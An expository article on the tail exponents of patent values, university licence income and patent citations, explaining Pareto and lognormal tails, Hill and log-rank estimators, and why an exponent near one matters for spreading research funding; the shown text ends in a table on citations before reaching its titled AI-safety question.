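# Estimated tail exponents of patent values, startup exits and drug revenues, and whether they apply to AI safety research

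## What a tail exponent measures and why the value one matters

The tail exponent of a probability distribution is a number that describes how fast very large values become rare. It is useful for describing payoffs from inventions and investments, which stray much further from their average than adult heights do. Most patents, startups and candidate drugs earn little, while a handful earn a great deal and can account for most of the total. Economists and investors have estimated tail exponents for several such payoffs, and many of the estimates are near one.

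A payoff with a tail exponent above one has a finite average, which the average of a large enough sample will approach. When the exponent is one or less, there is no finite average, and spreading money over many projects has different effects. Funders of AI safety research therefore have a reason to ask whether the tail exponent of its payoffs is above one.

### The exponent and its two notations

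Write X for the payoff of one project, picked at random from some population of projects. X has a power-law tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α).

The constant C fixes the scale, and the power α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, which is 8 when α = 3, 2 when α = 1 and about 1.6 when α = 0.7, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If the formula holds exactly from some minimum value upwards, the distribution is a Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who described the pattern in incomes in 1897. Mandelbrot (1960), in *The Pareto-Lévy Law and the Distribution of Income*, distinguished this "strong" law from a "weak" one, in which the frequencies only approach the formula as the values grow. Claims about real data are nearly always about the weak law.

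Some papers describe the same tail with a different number, the density exponent, which equals α + 1. The probability density is the rate at which P(X > x) falls as x rises, and differentiating C·x^(−α) gives a density of αC·x^(−α−1). *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) use density exponents throughout. The 2005 paper reports 2.30 for the populations of US cities, which means α = 1.30, and 1.83 for the intensity of solar flares, which means α = 0.83, below the boundary of one. A published "2.3" for startup investments, such as the one from the investment platform AngelList, may likewise mean α = 1.3. A reader who mistakes a density exponent of 2.3 for α will think extreme payoffs are much rarer than they are, and will miss that α is close to the value at which the average becomes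 infinite.

### Where the average and the variance disappear

The average of a payoff that is never negative equals the area under the curve P(X > x), from x = 0 upwards. Take a Pareto payoff with a minimum of 1. The stretch from 0 to 1 contributes an area of 1, and the stretch from 1 up to some ceiling M contributes

(1 − M^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

When α is above one, M^(1−α) shrinks to zero as the ceiling M rises, and the average approaches α/(α − 1). When α is below one, that term grows without limit, and so does the average. When α is exactly one, the area is the natural logarithm of M, which also grows without limit, adding about 2.3 for every tenfold rise in M. The variance depends on the average of X², for which the integral contains x^(1−α) instead of x^(−α). This raises the boundary from one to two, so the variance is infinite whenever α ≤ 2.

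Three Pareto payoffs, all with a minimum of 1, give a sense of the sizes involved.

| | α = 0.7 | α = 1.3 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median payoff | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Payoff that one case in a thousand exceeds | about 19,300 | 203 | 10 |
| Average, counting anything above 1,000 as 1,000 | 24 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Average, counting anything above 1 million as 1 million | 208 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Average with no ceiling | infinite | 4.3 | 1.5 |
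| Variance | infinite | infinite | 0.75 |
| Share of the total held by the top tenth | no stable value | 59 percent | 22 percent |

The medians are almost the same, so an observer who saw only typical projects could hardly tell which column they came from. But the one-in-a-thousand payoff, 1,000^(1/α), differs by a factor of nearly two thousand between the first column and the last.

The shares in the bottom row come from a formula Newman derives, in which the most valuable fraction p of cases holds p^((α−1)/α) of the total. The familiar rule that 20 percent of cases hold 80 percent of the value corresponds to α ≈ 1.16, or 2.16 in the density notation of *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024). The formula fails at α = 0.7 because the total and the part held by the top tenth are both infinite. In real samples at that exponent, the top tenth's share depends on how large the largest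 case happens to be, and it slowly approaches 100 percent as the sample grows.

A distribution can have an infinite mean even though every actual payoff is finite. Newman explains that the average of any one sample is finite, but a second sample will give a different average, occasionally an enormously different one, so neither reliably predicts the next. A stronger objection is that the amount of money in the world is finite, so the true mean must be finite too. Chen and Wang (2024) accept this in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that adding a bound to make the mean finite can give unstable or misleading results. The table shows that when α is below one, an estimate of the average depends largely on the assumed ceiling. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million multiplies the average almost ninefold at α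 = 0.7, but adds only about a tenth at α = 1.3.

A simple process can produce a payoff with no finite mean. Chen and Wang give the example of drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking its reciprocal, which has α = 1.

### What the boundary does to a spread budget

Suppose a funder divides a budget equally over n independent projects, each with the same Pareto payoff. The return per unit of money is the average of n draws. The largest draw is typically near the value that one case in n exceeds, which is n^(1/α). When α is below one, the largest draw is so big that the whole sum is of the same order; at α = 0.7, the sum of a large sample is on average about 3.3 times its largest member. *Towards a Revival of the Statistical Law of Pareto* (Mandelbrot, 1962) makes the general point that far out in the tail, a sum of Pareto payoffs behaves like the largest of them. Dividing the sum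 by n shows that, for α below one, the typical average grows like n^(1/α − 1).

For 100 projects at α = 0.7, the largest payoff is around 720, and n^(1/α − 1) is about 7.2. If payoffs follow a positive stable distribution, the average of 100 draws has exactly the same distribution as one draw multiplied by this factor. For Pareto payoffs, the expression gives only a rate of growth, so once n is large, a hundredfold increase in the number of projects raises the typical return per unit of money about sevenfold.

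Above α = 1, this gain disappears. At α = 1.3, the largest of 100 payoffs is around 35 and adds only 0.35 to an average whose long-run value is 4.3. With more projects, the average converges to 4.3 instead of continuing to grow. It converges slowly because the variance is still infinite. A hundredfold increase in projects reduces the typical error by a factor of about three, compared with ten at α = 3.

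Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove a stronger result for α ≤ 1: the average of several independent Pareto payoffs is more likely than a single payoff to exceed any given level x above the minimum. For example, suppose two projects have α = 1 and a minimum payoff of 1. Their average reaches 10 whenever either pays 19 or more, since the other pays at least 1. This happens with probability 2/19 − 1/361, or 10.2 percent, which leaves out the cases where both do moderately well. A single project reaches 10 with probability 10 percent. Spreading money across projects makes wins smaller but more frequent, and when α ≤ 1 the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size at every level x.

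The theorem's first application is to losses, where insurers who pool such losses make every bad outcome more likely. For gains, pooling raises the chance of exceeding any given payoff, and Chen and colleagues name research and development as a case. A funder who merely prefers more to less should then spread the budget, even if they are not risk-averse. Chen and colleagues also show that this dominance is impossible when the mean is finite, unless all the payoffs are equal. For α above one, *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) proves the more conventional result that spreading makes the average less variable, which matters to a cautious funder but not to one who cares only about expected value.

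The theorem holds when projects are independent or mildly negatively dependent, as when competitors race for the same prize. If all projects succeed or fail together, the average of a hundred is the same as a single draw, so spreading gives no advantage. The theorem also requires an infinite mean, and any payoff with a ceiling has a finite one. For such a payoff, the advantage of spreading cannot hold at every level, however heavy the tail looks below the ceiling.

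### The lognormal alternative

The lognormal distribution, the main alternative to a power law, can also produce a few enormous values. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. This often happens when many independent factors multiply, because the logarithm of the product is a sum of many small parts, and such sums tend to be normal. A lognormal payoff can be extremely skewed, but its mean and variance are always finite.

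Clauset and colleagues use an example of a lognormal payoff whose logarithm has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. The payoff has a median of 1.35 and a mean of about 10. On a graph with logarithmic axes, P(X > x) is a straight line with slope −α for a Pareto payoff, but a curve that bends steadily downwards for a lognormal one. In this example, the curve's local slope matches an α of about 0.85 at a payoff of 15, about 1.35 at 150 and about 1.9 at 1,500.

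The bend is hard to see in a small sample. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 cases above 15 from this lognormal, 100 from a power law with α = 1.5, and 100 from an exponential distribution, whose tail is far thinner than either. All three sets looked roughly straight. Mandelbrot had already conceded that thin-tailed distributions can imitate a straight line with a steep slope, but he insisted that straightness with a low slope "signifies a great deal indeed". Judging by the numbers above, he seems to have been too confident, since a wide lognormal can also pass through slopes near one. Researchers still dispute whether a lognormal or a power law fits patents and other innovation payoffs.

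### Estimating the exponent

Researchers usually estimate α in one of two ways. Both use only the k observations above a cut-off, the value where researchers assume the tail begins.

The log-rank slope comes from regressing the logarithm of each payoff's rank on the logarithm of the payoff, where the largest payoff has rank 1. A payoff's rank divided by the sample size estimates the probability that a case will be at least that large, so the logarithm of rank should fall along a straight line as the logarithm of the payoff rises. The estimate of α is the slope of the fitted line without its minus sign.

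Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, found two faults in the usual practice. The estimate is too low in small samples, which they largely cure by subtracting one half from every rank before taking logarithms. The standard error that regression software prints is also far too small. The software treats the points as independent, while sorting ties each one to its neighbours. The correct value is approximately

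α · √(2/k).

In their simulations with k = 50 and a true α of 1, the traditional regression gave an average estimate of 0.924 with a printed standard error of 0.024, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.185, almost eight times as large. With the corrected ranks, the average estimate was 1.011, and the formula gave a standard error of 0.202, close to the true 0.199. Older studies that quote exponents to within two or three hundredths from a few dozen cases probably relied on the standard error printed by the software, which is too small.

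The Hill estimator avoids regression. Divide each of the k payoffs by the cut-off, take natural logarithms, average them, and take the reciprocal of the average. The reasoning is short. If payoffs above the cut-off u follow a Pareto distribution, the chance that ln(X/u) exceeds t is e^(−αt), and a quantity with that distribution has a mean of 1/α. Clauset and colleagues note that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α under which the observed data are most probable. In the notation of the tail exponent its standard error is approximately

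α / √k.

For the same number of tail observations k, the standard error of the log-rank slope is √2 times that of the Hill estimate. With 50 tail observations and an estimate of 1.3, the Hill standard error is 0.18, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.94 to 1.66. The log-rank standard error is 0.26, which gives about 0.79 to 1.81. Both intervals include 1, so we can't tell from either whether the mean is finite. Bottazzi, Pirino and Tamagni (2014), in *Zipf Law and the Firm Size Distribution*, tested how well each method distinguishes nearby values of α. With 500 observations and a true α of 1.1, a test based on the Hill estimate correctly rejected α = 1 in about 70 percent of simulated samples, compared with 15 to 20 percent for tests based on log-rank slopes. With 50 observations, all the methods did much worse.

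These error formulas don't account for the choice of cut-off. A high cut-off leaves few observations and a noisy estimate, while a low one includes cases from the body of the distribution, where the power law does not hold. Many researchers choose by eye, looking for the point where the log-log graph becomes straight. Others draw a Hill plot, which shows the Hill estimate for every possible k, and look for a flat stretch; Chen and Wang suggest a k of roughly 1 to 5 percent of the sample. Still others keep a fixed fraction of the sample, such as the top tenth.

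Clauset and colleagues prefer to choose the cut-off by an automatic rule. They fit a power law to the data above each candidate cut-off, measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance), and keep the cut-off with the smallest gap. Their rule of thumb is that about 50 tail observations are enough for a reliable exponent once the cut-off is known, but finding the cut-off takes about 1,000, at least in the deliberately difficult case they tested. However, *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) cites earlier work in which the procedure wrongly rejected data simulated from a true power law.

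A badly placed cut-off can move an estimate of α across 1. Bottazzi and colleagues simulated samples of 2,000 from a distribution whose tail exponent is exactly 1 far out but whose curve is steeper closer in. Under the strongest distortion they tried, the Hill estimate averaged 1.18 from the top 50 cases and 1.48 from the top 500. The estimate from 500 cases also had the smaller standard error, about 0.07, and the test rejected the true value of 1 in essentially every run. An analyst using those 500 cases would have confidently reported a finite mean, although the distribution has none. With lognormal data, a lower cut-off instead reduces the estimate of α, because it takes in the flatter part of the curve.

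## What patents are worth to their owners

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years. Its private value is what it earns the owner, which may be far less than the invention is worth to society. Patents are rarely sold at publicly known prices, so researchers infer their values. Some ask the owner or the inventor for the lowest price the owner would have accepted. Others look at how long the owner paid the annual fees that keep the patent in force, or at how the owner's share price moved when the patent office granted the patent.

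These methods value slightly different things. An owner who sells a patent but still wants to use the invention has to pay the buyer for permission, so the lowest price the owner would accept covers the profits from the invention as well as the advantage of excluding competitors (Gambardella 2023, *Private and social functions of patents*). A renewal fee buys only another year of legal protection, and a firm that could have kept its process secret might pay little for that even if the invention was very profitable. A share price reflects whatever investors expect to follow from the grant, which may include later patents that build on it.

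### An exponent below one half

The economist Frederic Scherer made an early estimate in 1965, using a 1957 mail survey by Barkev Sanders and colleagues. The survey went to the owners of a random two percent of the US patents issued in 1938, 1948 and 1952. Among patents in use for which owners reported a gain, the average was $577,000 and the median about $25,000. When the patents that had earned nothing, lost money or not yet come into use are included, the average falls to about $112,000 and the median to around zero.

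Scherer plotted the profits and judged the shape of the distribution by eye. *Definition and Construction of Variables*, a chapter from a study of research by food manufacturers, quotes his conclusion that the test suggested a Pareto-type distribution with an α "of less than .5". Later writers sometimes round this to "about 0.5". The figure must be a tail exponent in the usual sense, not a density exponent, because a density that falls as slowly as x^(−0.5) has an infinite area under its tail, and probabilities must add up to one. It is very low for a tail exponent. In a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, one case in a thousand is more than a million times the minimum.

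His graph shows no margin of error, though, and payoffs with a finite mean could have produced a similar estimate. If payoffs were lognormal, with the mean and median that Sanders found among the profitable patents, the standard deviation of their logarithms would be about 2.5. In a very large sample of such payoffs, the Hill estimate of the tail exponent would be 0.50 from the upper half and 0.67 from the top quarter.

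### The German patents of 1977

Three decades later, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997) collected better data for *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* by getting values directly from the holders of German patents. They chose patents whose owners had applied in 1977 and had paid every renewal fee, a total of DM 16,075 per patent, until protection ran out in 1995. Their survey and interviews yielded usable values for 772 inventions of German origin and 222 of US origin.

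To answer the question, which Gambardella reproduces, owners had to imagine that they were back in 1980 but knew exactly how much profit the invention would go on to make. They then had to state the lowest price at which they would have sold the patent to an unconnected buyer who made a genuine offer and would use the patent rights in full. Owners therefore valued their patents in hindsight, knowing whether the product had sold, but they still had to guess what would have happened if somebody else had held the patent.

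Owners first placed each patent in a broad class of value. *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022) lists five classes, the highest of which began at DM 5 million. Patents worth DM 6 million and DM 600 million would both fall into that class, so the owners' answers alone could not show how values were distributed in the upper tail. The interviews provided that detail for the most valuable German patents. Gambardella's version of the classes has a further division at DM 50 million, and he reports that the five patents above it held 54 percent of the value of the whole sample. One patent was worth around a billion marks.

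The average depends heavily on that single case. Gambardella calculates a mean of DM 4.4 million by valuing each patent at the midpoint of its class and the five most valuable at DM 75 million each. At that value, the five would hold only about 11 percent of the total, not 54 percent, so they must have been worth much more. Counting just the billion-mark patent at its reported value raises the mean of all 772 patents by DM 1.2 million, or more than a quarter.

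### The slopes, and where the tail begins

In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) tabulated these patents alongside university royalties, startup investments and new drugs. For each sample, they reported the share of total value held by the top tenth and two log-rank slopes, one fitted to all the cases and one to the right tail (roughly the most valuable quarter). These slopes are tail exponents, not density exponents.

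| | German origin | US origin |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 772 | 222 |
| Top-tenth share | 88 percent | 81 to 85 percent |
| Slope, all cases | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Slope, right tail | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Cases in the right tail | 81 | 63 |

The share for the US inventions is a range because the top class had no upper limit, so Scherer and colleagues tried averages of $200 million and $250 million for the patents in it. The German share also varies between publications. Vigil and Zhang cite 84 percent, from another article on the same survey.

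The slopes differ so much between the rows because the German data do not lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The curve starts out shallow and steepens as values rise, despite the billion-mark patent at the far end. In the shallow part, where the slope is 0.42, value has to rise about fivefold to halve the number of patents, compared with 2.2-fold at a slope of 0.87. The slope over all cases describes how skewed the sample is, which is how Scherer and colleagues presented it, but it is not an estimate of how the largest values behave. The right-tail slope is therefore the one to compare with the boundary of one.

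Scherer and colleagues did not use a test to decide where the right tail begins. They aimed for the top 25 percent, and where they had only classes of value, they extended the tail to the next class boundary. This gave 63 US inventions, or 28 percent. A quarter of the German sample would have been 193 patents, but they kept only the patents in the tail with detailed interview data, which left 81, about a tenth of the sample. The German slope therefore rests on a narrower part of the distribution than the US slope. On a curve that steepens with value, a narrower tail gives a higher exponent, which may explain some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.43.

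The corrected standard error for a log-rank slope, α·√(2/k), is 0.14 for the German tail and 0.08 for the US one. The 95 percent interval for the German exponent runs from 0.60 to 1.14, which includes one, so the mean could be finite or infinite. The US interval runs from 0.28 to 0.58, well below one, but the formula assumes a separate value for each patent and is only a rough guide for data grouped into classes. Both slopes are probably a few percent too low because they were estimated before the small-sample correction was introduced.

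Scherer and colleagues tested whether links between patents could cause the bend. Several patents often protect one product, so a very valuable patent can raise or lower the value of its neighbours. They drew three sets of 200 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, then raised or lowered each value by a random fraction of the values next to it. The graphs, which were straight by construction, became distinctly curved. The curvature was slight when neighbours could only add value. A bend in patent data could therefore appear even if the values of the underlying inventions follow a power law, although Harhoff and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted the German values best.

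### Values inferred from renewal fees

The renewal method needs no questionnaire and can cover nearly every patent in a country. *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries* (Schankerman and Pakes, 1985) sets out the reasoning for the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Each patent earns its owner some return from legal protection in its first year, and the return then decays at a rate common to all patents of the same age and year, while the renewal fee rises with age. A sensible owner renews as long as the coming year's return is at least as large as the fee.

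If a tenth of patents lapse when the renewal fee is $100, their owners valued another year of protection at less than $100. Each fee gives one such point on the distribution of returns. By combining many ages and years, the model can estimate both the spread of first-year returns and the rate at which they decay. In Britain and France, owners had dropped more than half of their patents by the eighth year, and only a quarter survived past the thirteenth. Since the fees were modest, most patents were evidently worth very little.

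But the fees are never large, so the method reveals little about the most valuable patents. An owner who pays the last fee shows only that the final year of protection was worth at least that much, and the owner of a billion-mark invention pays the same as everyone else. Schankerman and Pakes warned that, for this reason, their data might not determine the tail precisely. The German survey examined the patents that renewal data can't tell apart.

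In renewal models, the tail therefore depends on the distribution that researchers assume. Schankerman and Pakes tried the lognormal, the Pareto and the Weibull, which has a thinner tail than the Pareto, and kept the lognormal because it fitted the renewal rates best. In their preferred versions, the standard deviation of the logarithm was about 1.4 in Germany, 1.6 in Britain and 1.9 in France. Renewal rates test the fit only over the range of values that the fees cover, and the largest payoffs lie far above that range.

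Later studies used different models or populations, and most of them report how concentrated value is, with results collected by Vigil and Zhang. In 1986 Pakes modelled owners as learning about their inventions over time, and he estimated that the top tenth of patents held 69 percent of the value in France, 56 percent in Britain and 47 percent in Germany. Barney's study of about 70,000 US patents issued in 1986 implies that the top tenth held 70 percent. Deng, who modelled applications as well as renewals at the European Patent Office, estimated about 85 percent for both drugs and electronics.

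In Schankerman's 1998 study of French patents, a lognormal again fit best, and Vigil and Zhang used the study's reported percentiles to reconstruct the whole distribution. In one group of electronics patents, 5 percent were worth more than 113,403 and 1 percent more than 481,429, in the study's currency units. Only one lognormal passes through both points, and under it the logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 2.12. The top tenth of patents then holds 80 percent of the value, provided the lognormal continues beyond the 99th percentile. If the tail instead followed a power law with an exponent below one from there on, the distribution would still fit both points but its mean would be infinite.

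### PatVal and the larger surveys

European researchers returned to surveys on a much larger scale. For the PatVal-EU survey, they approached inventors in six countries about 9,107 patents granted by the European Patent Office, with first filings between 1993 and 1997. They asked for the minimum price at which the owner would have sold the patent to a close competitor on the day of the grant. Inventors chose one of ten classes, from under €30,000 to over €300 million, each about three times as wide as the one before. Gambardella and co-authors analysed 8,217 answers and estimated a mean of about €3.1 million and a median of about €400,000.

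A follow-up survey called InnoS&T covered first filings from 2003 to 2005 and added Israel, Japan, the United States and more European countries. It asked for the combined value of all technically related patents, which partly addresses the problem that neighbouring patents share their value. Nearly 60 percent of the patents had no technically related patents. Gambardella estimates from 15,311 answers that a set of related patents has a mean value of €10.5 million and a median of €591,000. Dividing each set's value by its number of patents gives a mean of €4.6 million and a median of €338,000.

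Gambardella and his co-authors calculated all of these averages from fitted lognormal distributions, not directly from the answers. They took the logarithm of each class midpoint and used the mean and standard deviation of these logarithms as the lognormal's parameters. The averages are finite because they assumed a lognormal, which always has a finite mean. They did not estimate a tail exponent, but the published means and medians determine the standard deviation of the logarithm, which can be used to calculate the exponent an analyst would find by fitting a power law to the top of the same distribution. The table gives the Hill estimates of this exponent for a very large sample.

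| Lognormal fitted to | Standard deviation of the logarithm | α from top quarter | α from top tenth | α from top hundredth | Top-tenth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatVal-EU, single patents | 2.03 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.45 | 77 percent |
| InnoS&T, connected sets | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 87 percent |
| French electronics patents, from renewal fees | 2.12 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 80 percent |

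These three lognormals would all produce exponents below one in the top quarter of values, even though their means are finite. The German exponent of 0.87 is similar, so the German values could also be lognormal. Distinguishing a lognormal from a power law depends on the largest one percent of values, where a lognormal's exponent keeps rising and a power law's does not. Even in InnoS&T, that is only about 150 patents, most of them in open-ended or very wide value classes.

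The results were similar across industries, apart from chemicals. Gambardella attributes the exception mainly to pharmaceuticals, which had a fatter right tail and the largest share of patents worth more than a few hundred million euros. In Schankerman's renewal data, by contrast, the values of drug patents were less dispersed than those of electronics patents. A renewal model can hardly detect a few extremely valuable drug patents, because their owners pay the same fees as owners of modest ones. This may explain why the results differ.

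### The stock market's reaction

Estimates based on stock prices avoid both the open-ended class and the small fee. In 2017 Leonid Kogan and co-authors published values for patents granted to listed US companies between 1926 and 2010. According to Vigil and Zhang, Kogan's team took the company's return over three days from the grant and subtracted the market's return. They then estimated how much of the difference was due to the patent and multiplied that part by the company's market value. A patent that raises the value of a $10 billion company by 0.01% is worth $1 million on this measure.

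The median was $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, higher than in the European surveys. Kogan and co-authors explained that they covered only public companies and that investors may also have been pricing in future patents. They called the distribution fat-tailed. Vigil and Zhang express it as shares of value, not as an exponent. Using an update to 2019 with 2.8 million patents, they find that the top tenth of patents held from 52 percent of the value in mechanical engineering to 60 percent in electronics. If the values followed an exact Pareto distribution, these shares would imply exponents of about 1.4 and 1.3. This conversion is rough because the lower part of a real sample may not be Pareto.

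This tail also partly reflects differences in company size, not just differences between inventions. The method multiplies a small percentage change in share price by the value of the company, so if two patents move their owners' shares by the same percentage and one company is a hundred times larger, its patent will be valued a hundred times higher. Ordinary trading also moves share prices far more than most patents do, and any method for removing that noise has to assume something about how patent values vary.

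### What selection and guesswork do to the exponent

The German survey left out every patent that its owner had allowed to lapse. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, which used 962 of the surveyed inventions, found that patents renewed to full term were significantly more valuable than the lapsed ones. If patent values followed a true power law, P(X > x) = C·x^(−α), removing the less valuable patents would reduce the number of cases but leave α unchanged, because among patents worth more than some threshold u, the fraction worth more than x is (x/u)^(−α).

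If values are lognormal, selection does change the slope. Suppose that one patent in ten reaches full term and that these are the most valuable tenth. The top quarter of the survivors is then the top 2.5 percent of all patents. If the logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 2, the Hill estimate is 0.84 from the top quarter of all patents but 1.32 from the top quarter of the survivors. An estimate of 0.87 after this selection would require a standard deviation of about 3, which is larger than in any of the fits above. On these assumptions, the German tail is heavier than the lognormals from the larger surveys would predict. However, the calculation assumes that renewal sorts patents perfectly by value, and in practice the sorting is imperfect.

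Some inventions earn a great deal for a few years and then become obsolete, so their owners stop paying renewal fees. *Patent Protection*, a study of West German renewals in four technologies between 1953 and 1988, found that obsolescence was rapid. The 1977 survey misses these short-lived successes. If they are equally common at all values among very valuable patents, the exponent is unaffected. But if a patent's chance of lasting to full term keeps rising with its value x, the survey overrepresents the most valuable patents and its exponent is too low. For example, a chance that grew as x^0.1 would lower the exponent by 0.1.

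Gambardella expects the surveys of owners' guesses to overstate mean and median patent values, because the guesses are subjective and the samples contain too many important patents. In a check on PatVal-EU, managers, who should be less attached to the inventions, gave values not very different from the inventors'. Overstating every value by the same factor would not change α, since doubling every value moves the line on the graph sideways without changing its slope.

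Random errors in the owners' answers don't change the tail exponent either if the true values follow a power law. If an answer is the true value X multiplied by an independent error E, then for a given error it exceeds x when X exceeds x/E, which has a probability of about C·x^(−α)·E^α. Averaging over the errors changes the constant but not the exponent, as long as the errors themselves are not extremely heavy-tailed. If the true values are lognormal, the variance of ln E adds to that of ln X, so the errors make the tail look heavier. For example, if the standard deviation is 1.8 for ln X and 1 for ln E, so that a typical guess is off by a factor of nearly three, the exponent estimated from the top quarter falls from 0.93 to 0.81.

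An error that grows with value is more serious. If owners exaggerate great successes by a larger factor than modest ones, so that the reported value is proportional to X^1.2, the measured exponent is the true one divided by 1.2. A true exponent of 1.04 would then be measured as 0.87, which is below the boundary of 1. If owners instead understated their largest successes, the estimate would be too high.

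## Licence income, and why citations have thinner tails than money

Surveys of patent owners depend on guesses, but universities have records of what companies paid to license their patents. Universities rarely make or sell products themselves, so *Cite Seeing* (Sampat and Ziedonis, 2002) treats licence income as the main value of a patent to the university that owns it. This income is only part of the profit from the invention, because the licensee keeps the rest. If all licensees paid the same percentage of their sales, licence income would have the same tail exponent as sales.

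### What universities earned

Scherer and colleagues analysed two sets of royalties. The first covers all the royalties Harvard received between 1977 and 1995 on 118 licensed "bundles" of one or more related patents. The second covers the royalties six research universities received in each year from 1991 to 1994. The slopes in the table are log-rank slopes, as for the German patents.

| | Bundles | Top-tenth share | Slope, all cases | Slope, right tail | Cases in the right tail |
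|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84 percent | 0.41 | 0.71 | 30 |
| Six universities, 1991 | 350 | 93 percent | 0.50 | 0.64 | 153 |
| Six universities, 1992 | 408 | 92 percent | 0.51 | 0.65 | 186 |
| Six universities, 1993 | 466 | 91.5 percent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 214 |
| Six universities, 1994 | 411 | 92 percent | 0.52 | 0.65 | 233 |

Harvard's right-tail slope has a corrected standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.35 to 1.07. The interval extends above 1, so the mean could be finite. The standard errors for the six universities are 0.06 to 0.07, and all four intervals end below 0.8.

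That precision is misleading, because the "right tail" for the six universities covers about half the data. Scherer and colleagues had income data only in classes, so their cut-off took in between 44 and 57 percent of the bundles. Even a lognormal distribution gives a low slope over so wide a range. If its top tenth holds 92 percent of the total, its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 2.7, and the log-rank slope over the upper half of a very large sample is 0.60.

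The four years are also not independent tests. A bundle that earned a lot of licence income in 1991 probably earned well in 1992 too, so the same few bundles may produce all four slopes.

Sampat and Ziedonis collected newer data on 1,208 patents that the University of California and Columbia University applied for between 1980 and 1994. By the end of 1999 the universities had licensed 41 percent of them. Licence income includes upfront fees, annual fees, milestone payments and royalties, but not reimbursed legal costs. The top tenth of licensed technologies brought in 95 percent of the income for 1980 and 88 percent for 1990. Many of the licences still had years to run, so their total income is unknown.

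Sampat and Ziedonis did not estimate an exponent, and we cannot derive one from these shares. The Pareto formula for the top tenth's share holds only for α above one, so it always gives an exponent above one. It would give 1.02 for a share of 95 percent and 1.06 for 88 percent, even if the true exponent were 0.7. The shares do show that income was about as concentrated as in the older data.

### Citations compared with money

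Every patent lists earlier patents that are relevant to it. Applicants, their attorneys and patent office examiners all add these citations. Economists often measure a patent's importance by the number of later patents that cite it, because the counts are public and cover millions of patents whose value nobody has recorded.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, compared the tails of citations and money directly. For citations, they used two large sets of counts, from the European and US patent offices, and a small set for patents on computed tomography (CT) scanners. For money, they used owners' valuations of patents from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and Harvard's licence revenues. The Harvard figures probably overlap with those of Scherer and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

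For the citations and the Harvard revenues, they used the Hill estimator and let a statistical rule choose the cut-off from the data. The Dutch and British valuations came in classes, which the ordinary Hill estimator can't handle, so they used maximum likelihood for grouped data. Under a Pareto tail above a cut-off u, the chance that a value falls between class boundaries a and b is

(a/u)^(−α) − (b/u)^(−α).

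For the open-ended top class, the second term disappears. The estimate is the α that makes the observed number of patents in each class most probable, and it doesn't require an assumed average value for the top class. If each boundary is three times the one below it, about 46 percent of the patents above any boundary are also above the next when α = 0.7, compared with 33 percent when α = 1. Silverberg and Verspagen repeated the estimate with different definitions of where the tail begins.

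The exponents were around 3 to 5 for citations and 0.6 to 1 for money. In the 2004 working paper, Silverberg and Verspagen had estimated the exponent for money at about 0.7. US citations had significantly lower exponents than European ones, and both were roughly constant over time, although in the working paper they reported some rise in the US exponent in the last periods. With exponents of 3 to 5, citations have a finite mean and variance. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that the variance of innovation values, and possibly the mean, may not exist. They also judged that the distributions as a whole looked lognormal, and their case for a power law depends on where the tail begins.

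A preliminary draft by Sanditov (2005), *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, gives similar exponents for patents from a single year. It covers 50,263 US patents that American inventors applied for in 1989, and 61,799 European patents from the same year. The Hill plots for both sets levelled off between 3 and 4. By the end of 1999, the US patents had received 341,365 citations, of which the most cited patent had 245, or 0.07 percent. By contrast, a single patent accounted for a large part of the total value in the German survey.

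*A Penny for Your Quotes* (Trajtenberg, 1990) counted the citations that 456 US patents on CT scanners received from one another. Nearly half received none. The founding patent, by Godfrey Hounsfield of the British firm EMI, received 72, and the next most cited received 25. Applying the Hill estimator to the 17 patents with more than eight citations gives an exponent of about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.4. That is well below 3, but 17 patents are too few for a firm conclusion.

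The CT sample's tail may be heavy partly because the sample contains patents from every stage of a new field. The average number of citations fell from 15.7 for patents of 1973 to 1.3 for those of 1977. Trajtenberg tested whether the older patents were cited more only because they had more time to collect citations, and rejected that explanation by a wide margin. The early patents seem to have been more important, and pooling them with later ones makes the tail heavier than it would be for a single year's patents.

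### How steeply value would have to rise

Citations and money could have such different exponents if value rises much faster than the citation count. Let N be a patent's number of citations and suppose that its value is V = c·N^β, for some constant c and power β. V exceeds v exactly when N exceeds (v/c)^(1/β). If N has tail exponent α_N, then

P(V > v) = P(N > (v/c)^(1/β)) ≈ constant · v^(−α_N/β).

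The value exponent is therefore α_N/β. If citation exponents are 3 to 5 and the value exponent is 0.7, β must be between 4.3 and 7.1.

| β | Effect of doubling citations on value | Value exponent if α_N = 3 | Value exponent if α_N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 times | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 times | 0.75 | 1.25 |
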